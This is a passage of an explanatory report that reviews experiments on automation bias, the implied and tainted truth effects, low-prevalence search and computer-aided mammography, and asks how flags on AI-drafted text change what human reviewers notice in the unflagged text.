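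This result is compatible with that of Pennycook and colleagues, though the two are often contrasted. Clayton and colleagues note that their estimates are close to the 0.03 points in an early version of the other study, and that their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size. This table converts the results to points out of 100 to make the agreement easier to see. The last column covers only the unlabelled items that were false or AI-made, because those correspond to unflagged errors.

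| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, labelled items | Change in belief, unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | "Disputed" | −3.3 | +0.9 |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" | −8.0 | +0.7 |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" | −11.3 | +1.3 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" or "Misleading" | about −9 | +1.1 |

The effect on unlabelled items is close to one point in every row, although the labels' own effects differ by more than a factor of three. Only the first of these four estimates comes from an experiment large enough to establish such a small rise, so the agreement could partly be luck. Still, the estimates suggest that the effect on unlabelled items is not always a third of the warning's effect. The figures from Clayton and colleagues and from Pawelczyk and colleagues put the break-even share of labelled items at only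 about a tenth, compared with the third that Pennycook and colleagues estimated.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi's study of AI labels on headlines found no increase in belief in unlabelled items either. They suggest that misleading pictures may affect people differently from misleading text. If so, the results for text would be the better guide to AI drafts.

Evidence from real platforms is scarce. The experiments above took place in online surveys, and Pennycook and colleagues complained that Facebook released little data and made it very hard for outsiders to run their own studies. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a Twitter study by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, in which warning labels did not change overall how much people interacted with the labelled posts, although well-explained labels could reduce it. They also cite a review in which Martel and Rand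 conclude that warnings next to misinformation are an effective way to counter it. Both findings concern the direct effect of labels and do not settle whether labels change belief in unlabelled items.

### Warnings that make people doubt true items

Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make people doubt true things, which researchers call the *tainted truth effect*. Clayton and colleagues found it when they showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on a Facebook message with tips for spotting false news, before the headlines. Among people who saw no tags, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and in true headlines by 0.12 points, so it made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false.

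When "Rated false" tags followed the general warning, the warning's estimated effect on belief in true headlines was slightly positive (0.02 points). The tags may have led people to direct their suspicion at the tagged headlines. If so, flags on AI output could similarly keep a standing notice that the system can make mistakes from reducing trust in correct output, because the notice is much like the general warning and a flag is like a tag. But this evidence comes from one interaction in one experiment, and Clayton and colleagues did not find a similarly clear pattern with the "Disputed" tags.

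Hoes and colleagues, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, also found that three ways of fighting misinformation reduced belief in false information but made people more suspicious of authentic information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites earlier work in which labelling a text as misinformation lowered trust in unrelated information.

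Wang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that suspicion of a labelled article does not always spread to other news. They showed a news article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults and told half of them that ChatGPT had written it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but it did not make people more worried about misinformation in online news generally. The experiment used only one article, so it could not test belief in other articles.

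The implied truth effect and the tainted truth effect can occur together. Labels on some items give readers a reason to trust the rest more, because those items received no warning, and a reason to trust them less, because the labels show that the collection contains false items. Comparing against a control group without labels, as most of these experiments did, measures only the sum of the two effects.

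### From headlines to AI drafts

There is much less evidence from people reviewing marked text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights faulty reasoning in web pages. In an interview, one participant in its user study said that people may assume the text without highlights is fine. The researchers connected this with the implied truth effect, and suggested showing fewer highlights and letting people read the text before seeing any. The remark shows that the inference occurs to people, but not how often they make it or how much harm it does.

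The headline experiments are closer to AI review than to Facebook in the share of false items that get labelled. The "Disputed" tags in the first experiment marked 50% of the false headlines, and the FALSE stamps in the second marked 75%. Current AI flaggers find roughly 60% to 70% of planted errors in scientific papers, as the previous section described. Fact-checkers on Facebook reach a small share of posts, while a flagger usually scans the whole draft. A missing flag is therefore much stronger evidence of accuracy than a missing tag on Facebook, and it is reasonable for reviewers' trust to rise more.

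That level of recall is also well above every break-even share calculated here, which range from a tenth to a third. If reviewers reacted to flags as these participants reacted to labels, flags would lower their average belief in a draft's errors. This would not hold for omissions, which flaggers find much less often. A reviewer who assumes the flagger is as good at finding omissions as wrong numbers makes the same mistake as a Facebook user who overestimates how many stories get checked.

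Pennycook and colleagues are also concerned that, because fact-checkers tag blatant fabrications, tags may make slanted reports and conspiracy theories look more credible by comparison. Similarly, the probes described earlier mark invented names and citations but can miss a false link between a real judge and a real case. If marking the invented names in red makes the rest of the page look more reliable, the false link will look more reliable too.

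Other differences make it hard to predict the size of the effect. Half of the headlines in these experiments were false, whereas most claims in a good AI draft are correct, so belief has less room to rise. In the previous section's example, the chance that an unflagged claim is correct rises from 90% to 95.7%, while the chance that an unstamped headline was true rose from 50% to 80%. Pfänder and Altay, whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, also reviewed 67 papers and found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Reviewers of AI drafts may not share that tendency, particularly if the drafts are usually right.

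The headlines also came from many different outlets, while one model writes a whole draft. A tag on one story is little evidence about another outlet's honesty, but a flag that turns out to mark a real error is evidence that the same model may have made mistakes elsewhere in the draft. The suspicion that Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong describe could therefore be stronger in AI review than on social media and cancel more of the implied truth effect, though none of the experiments here tests this.

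A small change in belief would also rarely change what a careful reviewer does. Suppose flags elsewhere on the page lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk in an unflagged claim from 10% to 9%, about the typical effect in these studies. With the lookup and repair times from the previous section, a check becomes worthwhile when a missed error would waste 43 minutes, up from 40. The reviewer should therefore change their decision only for claims where a missed error would waste between 40 and 43 minutes.

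Ratings of belief and willingness to share are also poor substitutes for a count of errors found. The closest measure in the headline data is the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, which shows how well people told them apart. In the first experiment, the gap for untagged headlines was 31.0 points when no headlines had tags and 31.3 when some did, so people told them apart about equally well. In the second experiment, stamps on some headlines made people more willing to share the unstamped ones, especially the false ones, which narrowed the gap in willingness to share from 11.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

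Even this gap leaves out whether people read the unlabelled items at all, which matters a great deal in reviewing. The headline experiments asked about every item in turn, so participants had to look at the unlabelled ones before answering. A reviewer with a long draft can go from one flag to the next without reading the sentences in between.

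## Why would a missing flag change what a reviewer notices?

A reviewer may miss more errors in unflagged text because the missing flag looks like approval, because flags elsewhere draw attention away, or because the reviewer leaves the search to the software. In laboratory experiments with automated aids, people often miss more of the problems that the aid fails to point out. This happens even when researchers tell them the aid is imperfect, so a mistaken belief about missing flags cannot be the whole explanation.

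The first mechanism is *inference*. The reviewer assumes that the flagger would have marked the passage if it were wrong, which is the reasoning behind the implied truth effect. Telling the reviewer how many errors the flagger misses should reduce the reviewer's trust in unflagged passages to a justified level.

Flags can draw a reviewer's *attention* away from unflagged text, whatever the reviewer believes about that text. A red phrase stands out, so the reviewer looks at it first and spends less time on the words around it. This would happen even if the reviewer knew exactly what a missing flag meant, but only on a page that has flags.

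To save effort, a reviewer may not look for errors that the software missed, even when they know it misses some, because it has already done part of the searching. This should get worse when the reviewer has other things to do.

| Mechanism | Would an explanation of missing flags remove it? | Could it happen on a page with no flags? | What should make it stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Yes, apart from justified trust | Yes | A belief that the flagger catches almost everything |
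| Attention | No | No | More flags, or brighter ones |
| Saved effort | Not by itself | Yes | A heavy workload and an aid that is usually right |

The mechanisms can overlap. For example, a reviewer who correctly infers that unflagged text is safer has good reason to spend less effort on it.

### Problems that the aid did not announce

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events but missed six of the 100.

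Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Both groups faced the same events, so the difference cannot be due to the aid missing only the hard ones.

Inference does not explain this result well. The researchers had told the students that the aid might fail to detect some events but that the gauges and the map were always right. The students still missed events the aid did not announce, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. Afterwards, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%.

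The results fit better with the idea that the aid let students put in less effort. Students who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring missed more of the six events (a correlation of 0.44), though a questionnaire given after the task cannot show which caused which. Any effort saved did not noticeably help elsewhere, since the students with the aid were no better with the joystick than the other group and found the session just as difficult.

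Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. But students who had the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it (88.7 compared with 83.7), even though it gave six wrong instructions and they followed most of them.

A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, comes closer to testing whether an explanation helps. One group learned in training that people tend to overlook events an aid does not announce, and that they could prevent this by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and neither the training nor a second person made a significant difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published these results separately, report that the same training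 did reduce commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid. One possible reason is that people are reminded to check the aid when it gives an instruction, but have no such reminder when it is silent.

This counts against inference as the only mechanism but does not rule it out. The researchers described the aid as quite reliable but never told the students how many events it missed. A reviewer who knows that a flagger misses four errors in ten has more information for interpreting a missing flag.

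### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an alarm has two parts. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to act when there is an alert, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act when there is none. A reviewer who looks up a flagged phrase is complying, and one who passes over an unflagged phrase is relying.

In theory, compliance (acting on flags) should depend on precision, so false alarms should weaken it. Reliance (trusting unflagged claims) should depend on the chance that an unflagged claim is correct. That chance rises with recall, so misses should weaken reliance.

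Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their experiment, 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a system failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and each of the others had one of the three alarms in this table. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake their alarm would make.

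| Alarm | Failures announced | Alarms that were real | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 1.69 seconds |

The results for misses matched the theory. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded quickly when it sounded, but they did not trust its silence. They caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but they steered worse because they had to keep watching the gauge.

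This is very different from Skitka's experiment, in which people missed 41% of the unannounced events. The tasks differed, but Skitka's aid also announced 94% of events, while this alarm announced only 20% of failures. People may search more carefully when they know an aid misses a lot. If so, reviewers would be most likely to overlook unflagged errors when the flagger catches most errors, although there would also be fewer unflagged errors to find.

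Students whose alarm often sounded for nothing but never missed a failure steered worse even while it was silent. This suggests that they kept checking the gauge, although silence from this alarm always meant that nothing had failed. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during a similar task in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alarms in that study also drew attention to the instruments and away from other work.

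*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw either a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", a form of two-sided marking. One part of the experiment varied the accuracy of the red signals and kept the green ones right 90% of the time. Students relied on the green signals when the red ones were right 95% of the time, but not at all when the red ones were right only 75%. In the other part, changing the accuracy of the green signals had no measurable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

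Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily. That cannot fully explain the results of Wiczorek and colleagues, because they showed students after every image whether their answer was right. People may also be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid would make them stop relying on it when it raises no alarm.

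If reviewers behave the same way, a flagger with many false flags could keep them checking the unflagged text, but it would be a poor way to do so. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students whose alarm often went off falsely were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those whose alarm often missed failures and those who had no alarm.

In both experiments, people also learned after every trial whether they had been right. A reviewer who looks up a flagged phrase finds out immediately if the flag was false, but may learn about an unflagged error only when a client complains weeks later, or never. Reviewers may therefore learn much more about a flagger's false alarms than about its misses.

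### Marks that draw the eye

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied displays that mark targets for soldiers by having participants search simulated military scenes while cues in a head-mounted display pointed to some of the targets. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that the cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called *attentional tunnelling*. This is especially worrying when the unmarked target is the more important one, like the deadline in the paralegal's draft. Yeh also found that the effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

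More recent tests have found weaker evidence of this. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, one on an ordinary screen, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a rarer, higher-priority target, which never had one. Cues made the search for routine targets faster and more accurate. In all three experiments, people missed the high-priority target slightly more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant even with the data combined (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more. Each person saw few high-priority targets, so the experiments could easily have missed a real effect.

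Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) found a large effect in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. They asked 163 people to look for a T among Ls on a background that resembled a breast X-ray. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, every image with a T had a red circle somewhere. The circle was around the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other.

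| Share of Ts found | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T inside the circle | | 89% | 84% |
| T outside the circle | 63% | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts | 63% | 78% | 67% |

People with the reliable circles found many more Ts overall but far fewer of those the circle missed. As in the prescribing experiment, whenever the circle missed a T, there was also a false mark, so the 42% measures the effect of both together.

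The unreliable circles help separate the mechanisms because they also attracted attention but did not make people miss more Ts elsewhere. People found a T faster inside one of these circles than in an image without circles. A mark that attracts attention therefore does not always make people overlook the rest of the image, though it sometimes can. In an earlier experiment by Moher, people gave up searching sooner when the image contained a conspicuous object that was never the target.

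The group with reliable circles also gave up sooner. When an image had a circle but no T, they searched for 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. They also stopped early, after 3.5 seconds, on images with no circle. Since those images had no mark to distract them, this suggests they had got into the habit of searching less.

Participants' beliefs about the circles were fairly accurate. When a circle marked an L, they estimated on average a 23% chance that a T was somewhere else in the image. The actual chance, given the experiment's design, was 20%, compared with 33% for an image without circles. Participants therefore had some reason to search less, and they did not underestimate the risk. Reviewers could likewise miss more unflagged errors without trusting unflagged text too much.

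Moher and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Kunar and Watson told participants to ignore such marks completely. The instruction reduced misses when the marks were wrong, but participants still relied on the marks too much.

### The spell-checker experiment

The closest early parallel to flagged AI text is the wavy underline in a word processor. In 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues published an experiment in which 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. When on, the checker underlined five errors, missed five others, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and wrongly underlined five correct passages.

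The researchers divided the students by their verbal scores on a standard admissions test. With the checker on, both groups fixed more of the underlined errors, and the weaker group caught up with the stronger one. But the stronger students left about twice as many unflagged errors in the letter with the checker on as with it off, and did no better on them than the weaker students. Both groups also introduced errors into correct passages because the checker had underlined them.

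Both groups edited the same letter, so comparing them is a fair test of detection. The result also supports the earlier calculation that flags can help a weak reviewer and harm a strong one.

Students did worse overall with the checker on. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, among the study's 33 undergraduates, the stronger students averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, and the weaker students averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Both averages with the checker exceed the 15 places the researchers had prepared, so they must also count something else, perhaps new mistakes that students made while editing.

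The letter was designed to be hard for the software, which caught only half of the errors (50% recall) and was wrong in half of its flags (50% precision). The GPT-5 checker described earlier did better on both measures, so its flags should help reviewers more and lead to fewer bad changes. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 65 students, split into four groups.

Galletta and colleagues thought that the students had a false sense of security and also wanted to avoid effort, but they did not test these explanations separately. The underlines may also have drawn the students' eyes from one marked phrase to the next.

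### Why people miss rare errors

Flags also change how common errors are in the unflagged text. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in at most one image in ten. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

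A flagger makes errors rarer in the unflagged part of a draft. In the earlier example, one unflagged claim in 23 is wrong, instead of one in ten. A better flagger leaves fewer errors behind, but a reviewer may miss a larger share of them. This would happen even if the reviewer ignored the flags and had no opinion about what they meant.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list three ways rarity can lead people to miss a target. They may stop searching sooner, they may need more evidence before accepting something as a target, or their eyes may be less drawn to things that look like one. Similarly, a reviewer might stop reading early, read a wrong date and accept it, or skim past the date.

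Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that finding some targets keeps people alert mainly to others of the same kind. Participants found more rare targets when the search included extra images that contained a known target. When people were looking for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra images. Similarly, correcting several flagged invented names might keep a reviewer alert to other invented names but do little to help them notice a wrong deadline. These experiments did not test this with text.

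Mind wandering may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 images for a coloured T, which appeared in 10% of images for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the images, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses this accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups.

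A person whose mind wanders has not decided to leave the search to the machine. Mind wandering also makes the time a reviewer spends on a page a poor measure of checking. When no target was present, people took longer to answer if their minds had wandered. A reviewer could spend several minutes on a long unflagged passage and take in very little of it.

### Practice, accountability and workload

People can start relying on an aid quickly. In an exploratory analysis of people's first 30 images, Moher and colleagues found that those with the reliable circles were already finding fewer of the Ts outside them than the group without circles (48% compared with 65%). In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, people relied on the green signals as strongly in the first block with signals as in the second.

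Professional experience does not prevent these problems either. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots experienced with computerised cockpits on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signals that had not occurred.

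In the same experiment, the researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. If feeling accountable does make people more careful, a signature box at the end of an AI draft would help only reviewers who took the responsibility seriously.

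Other attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have had limited success. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording made people better at finding targets overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common ones. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the gap, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect, so reminding oneself that the search is important is not enough.

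Workload probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect because neither of these experiments compared a light workload with a heavy one. Skitka's students had to steer continuously while watching for events, and Dixon and colleagues' students had to steer less well to catch the failures their alarm missed. A reviewer with a queue of drafts faces a similar trade-off, since every minute spent on unflagged text delays the next draft. A reviewer with nothing else to do may check unflagged text more carefully than these students watched their gauges.

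## Do clinicians miss more of what the software did not mark?

In experiments, clinicians tend to miss more of what the software left unmarked. Readers of breast X-rays found a smaller share of the unmarked cancers with the software than readers did without it. Medical students missed dangerous prescriptions more often when the software put its alert on a different drug. Records from ordinary clinics do not show whether the same happens there, because overall detection rates do not separate the cancers the software marked from those it missed.

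### How software marks a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In a screening programme, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer, and the reader decides whom to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots for the reader. American regulators approved it for mammography in the late 1990s. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, its use in US digital screening grew from 5% of mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

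Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) describe a typical computer-aided detection system for mammograms in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. The system puts an asterisk over a possible lump and a triangle over a cluster of calcium specks, and makes the mark larger when a cancer is more likely. They set it to detect about 85% of lumps and 98% of calcium clusters. At that setting it placed an average of 2.5 false marks per woman, so a reader who screened 1,000 women would see about 2,500 false marks and only a handful of cancers.

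Readers therefore learn to dismiss most marks, but a mammogram with no marks can be quite informative. Gilbert and colleagues ran the software on mammograms from 1996. It correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had found at the time, so at most 6% of those mammograms had no marks, compared with 36% of mammograms from healthy women. By the formula used earlier for unflagged claims, the absence of marks cuts the odds of such a cancer to about a sixth, while a mark anywhere on the image multiplies them by only about one and a half. Readers are thus justified in feeling somewhat reassured by an unmarked mammogram.

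US rules are meant to stop that reassurance from doing harm. As Nover, Jagtap and colleagues explain in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, to read a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to drop a finding because the software left it unmarked. Under these rules, the marks can only add findings. The rules work only if radiologists search as thoroughly as they would without software and keep their findings even when the software doesn't mark them.

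### Cancers with no mark, or with marks in the wrong place

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) is the most detailed test of how readers handle cancers that the software did not mark. It built on a British trial in which 50 readers saw 180 cases both with and without CAD. The marks made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers found or the share of healthy women they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how its misses affected readers.

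Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. Because that was so low, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the software, and they recalled 68%. The table shows the share of decisions in which readers recalled a woman with cancer.

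| Where the software put its marks | Cancers | Readers without software | Readers with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Only in other places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Nowhere | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Both groups read the same mammograms, so the gap cannot be due to the software missing only the hard cancers. The gap was widest on mammograms with no marks at all, where marks could not have caused it by distracting readers from the cancer.

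Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched images with no marks less thoroughly, or they may have seen the abnormality, been unsure about it, and taken the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. A reviewer of an AI draft could err in the second way by pausing at an odd-looking date, noticing that it has no flag, and reading on.

Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. Six of the most experienced readers reviewed all the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers used their ratings to classify six cancers as invisible. With those six excluded, readers found 54% of the cancers on images the software left blank when they worked without it, and 33% when they used it. On images the software marked only away from the cancer, they found 67% without it and 55% with it. Both differences were still statistically significant, but the result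 for blank images was now based on only five cancers, and one of them accounted for about half of the correct recalls with the software.

The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first results. The readers with software did worse even on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference could be chance, or these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, part of the gap on the unmarked cancers was not caused by missing marks. The readers with software also recalled fewer healthy women. Among healthy women whose mammograms the software had not marked, readers recalled 12% without the software and 6% with it.

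That last difference may be a real benefit of the software. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the original trial, in which the same people had read each case with and without the software. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman tended to move towards the correct decision when they had the software. The absence of marks seems to have reassured them, rightly in these cases.

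The readers also had little idea that the software had become much less reliable. It missed 67% of the cancers in the new set, up from roughly 30% in the trial, and nobody told them. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful than in the trial. With AI drafts, a flagger's recall can also fall sharply from one kind of text to another, as described earlier, and a reviewer who has learned to trust it on one kind may keep trusting it on the next.

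### The same radiologists with and without marks

In an Italian experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), the same 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms without software and then again with it one or two weeks later, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years of a mammogram that the screening programme had passed as normal, so these were hard cases.

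The software did not mark 16 of the cancers, and the radiologists made 304 readings of these in each round. They suspected cancer in 77 readings (25%) without the software and in only 31 (10%) with it. Ordinary inconsistency between rounds would not explain this drop, because it would have added about as many suspicions as it removed. But the radiologists always read with the software second, so the drop could be due partly or entirely to something else that changed between the rounds.

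Ciatto and colleagues' main result leaves out this loss. They report that the software raised the share of cancers detected from 32.2% to 42.1%. For the second figure, they assumed that a radiologist who suspected a cancer without the software would never drop the suspicion because a mark was missing, which is how CAD is supposed to work. Replacing the 77 suspicions they assumed with the 31 that radiologists actually reported lowers the total from 248 detections to at most 202, or about 34% of the cancers, and removes most of the gain.

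The medical news site Patient Care reports a similar finding from an American study led by Stephen Taplin, which used 341 mammograms selected from more than 56,000. When CAD did not mark a visible abnormality, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than they were without CAD. Taplin said that "it is hard to ignore the technology". *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, also cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which marks seemed to reduce the detection of cancers in unmarked areas, though only a few radiologists took part.

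Directly comparing how often readers catch marked and unmarked cancers can exaggerate the effect of missing marks. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, readers using CAD recalled 82% of the women whose cancer was marked and only 15% of those whose cancer was not. But doctors diagnosed nearly all the unmarked cancers months or years after the mammogram, and many may not have been visible on it. Gilbert and colleagues argued from the same figures that the readers were not misled, since they recalled 29 women whose cancer had no correct mark. Neither figure shows how the missing marks affected readers, because nobody read the same mammograms without the software for comparison.

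### Volunteers who search thousands of images

Few radiologists have time for experiments with thousands of images, so psychologists train volunteers to find one kind of cancer and test them instead. In 2017 experiments by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right spot, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong. Kunar calls this "over-reliance".

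*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) gives enough detail to check whether relying on the software was reasonable. Students saw 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a mark on the cancer, 20 had a mark somewhere else and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a mark. The students knew that the marks could be wrong or missing.

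The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was right, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. This fits the odds of finding a cancer. Only 20 of the 695 unmarked images (2.9%) contained one. If a student saw that a marked spot was harmless, the chance of a cancer elsewhere on the image was 20 in 245 (8.2%). It made sense to search unmarked images less, although the cancers on them were then the most likely to be missed. Readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues also did worst on unmarked images.

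If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they may be least careful with a page that has no flags, because even a few flags would show them that the model was uncertain about some of the material.

Eye tracking suggests that the software can also affect the search before any marks appear. Kunar describes an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image during their first, unaided search if they knew that a second look with CAD would follow than if there was no CAD. Du-Crow and colleagues call this a "safety net" effect, because people expect the software to catch whatever they miss. The participants were not radiologists. If radiologists do the same, reading the image first protects them from being steered by the marks but does not guarantee a full search.

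In other eye-tracking experiments, by Drew and colleagues and by Russell and Kunar, people searched for a letter among similar ones and also showed signs of over-reliance. These results and the safety net effect fit the saved-effort mechanism described earlier better than the idea that people simply misunderstand what a missing mark means.

### An explicit all-clear

CAD leaves an area unmarked when it finds nothing suspicious there. Some newer systems report a result for every image, including an explicit all-clear when they find nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two designs with a total of 152 student volunteers across four experiments. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software showed its result as a short message beside the image, with no marks on the image.

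In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". In both designs, the software caught 20 of the 30 cancers and raised a false alarm on 90 of the 270 healthy images. An image without a warning therefore had a 5.3% chance of containing a cancer, whether it had no message or was marked "Cancer Absent".

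People missed the fewest cancers when the software showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. When every image had a verdict, they missed more cancers overall, and the gap in miss rates between cancers with a warning and cancers without one was also wider. The all-clear messages brought no measurable benefit, since the number of false alarms was about the same.

The all-clear message added no information beyond the absence of a warning, so any extra trust it produced was unjustified. Distraction is also an unlikely cause, because nothing on the image competed for attention. But the design has weaknesses, because Patterson and Kunar compared separate experiments and had no group without software. One result also made little sense. When the message read "Cancer Likely" and appeared only on suspicious images, people missed a larger share of the cancers with a warning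 than of those without one. This makes the gap in the warnings-only design look smaller than it might have otherwise.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier news experiment, in which adding TRUE stamps removed the extra trust in unstamped headlines, but the positive marks meant different things. A TRUE stamp meant the headline had passed a separate check that was always right, and unchecked headlines had no stamp. "Cancer Absent" appeared on everything the software had not flagged, including the ten cancers it had missed. A green mark on an AI draft could work either way, depending on whether something has verified the passage or the flagger has merely found nothing wrong with it.

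Radiologists may interpret an all-clear differently from a warning. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes an experiment in which radiologists estimated the probability of cancer after seeing the software's verdict and its false alarm rate. They took the false alarm rate into account only when the verdict was positive.

This is less of a mistake than it sounds. If the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, the odds of cancer after a warning fall by two-thirds, but the odds after an all-clear rise by just 29%. The share of cancers the software misses matters much more after an all-clear. If it misses 20% instead of 10%, the odds of cancer after an all-clear double.

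Goldenberg and Peled propose giving scans with a positive software result to more experienced staff and negative ones to less experienced staff. Patterson and Kunar advise against this for cancer screening. If less experienced readers depend more on the software, the cancers it missed would go to the people least likely to notice them. The same objection applies to an office that sends heavily flagged AI drafts to a senior lawyer and unflagged ones to a trainee.

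### What screening records show

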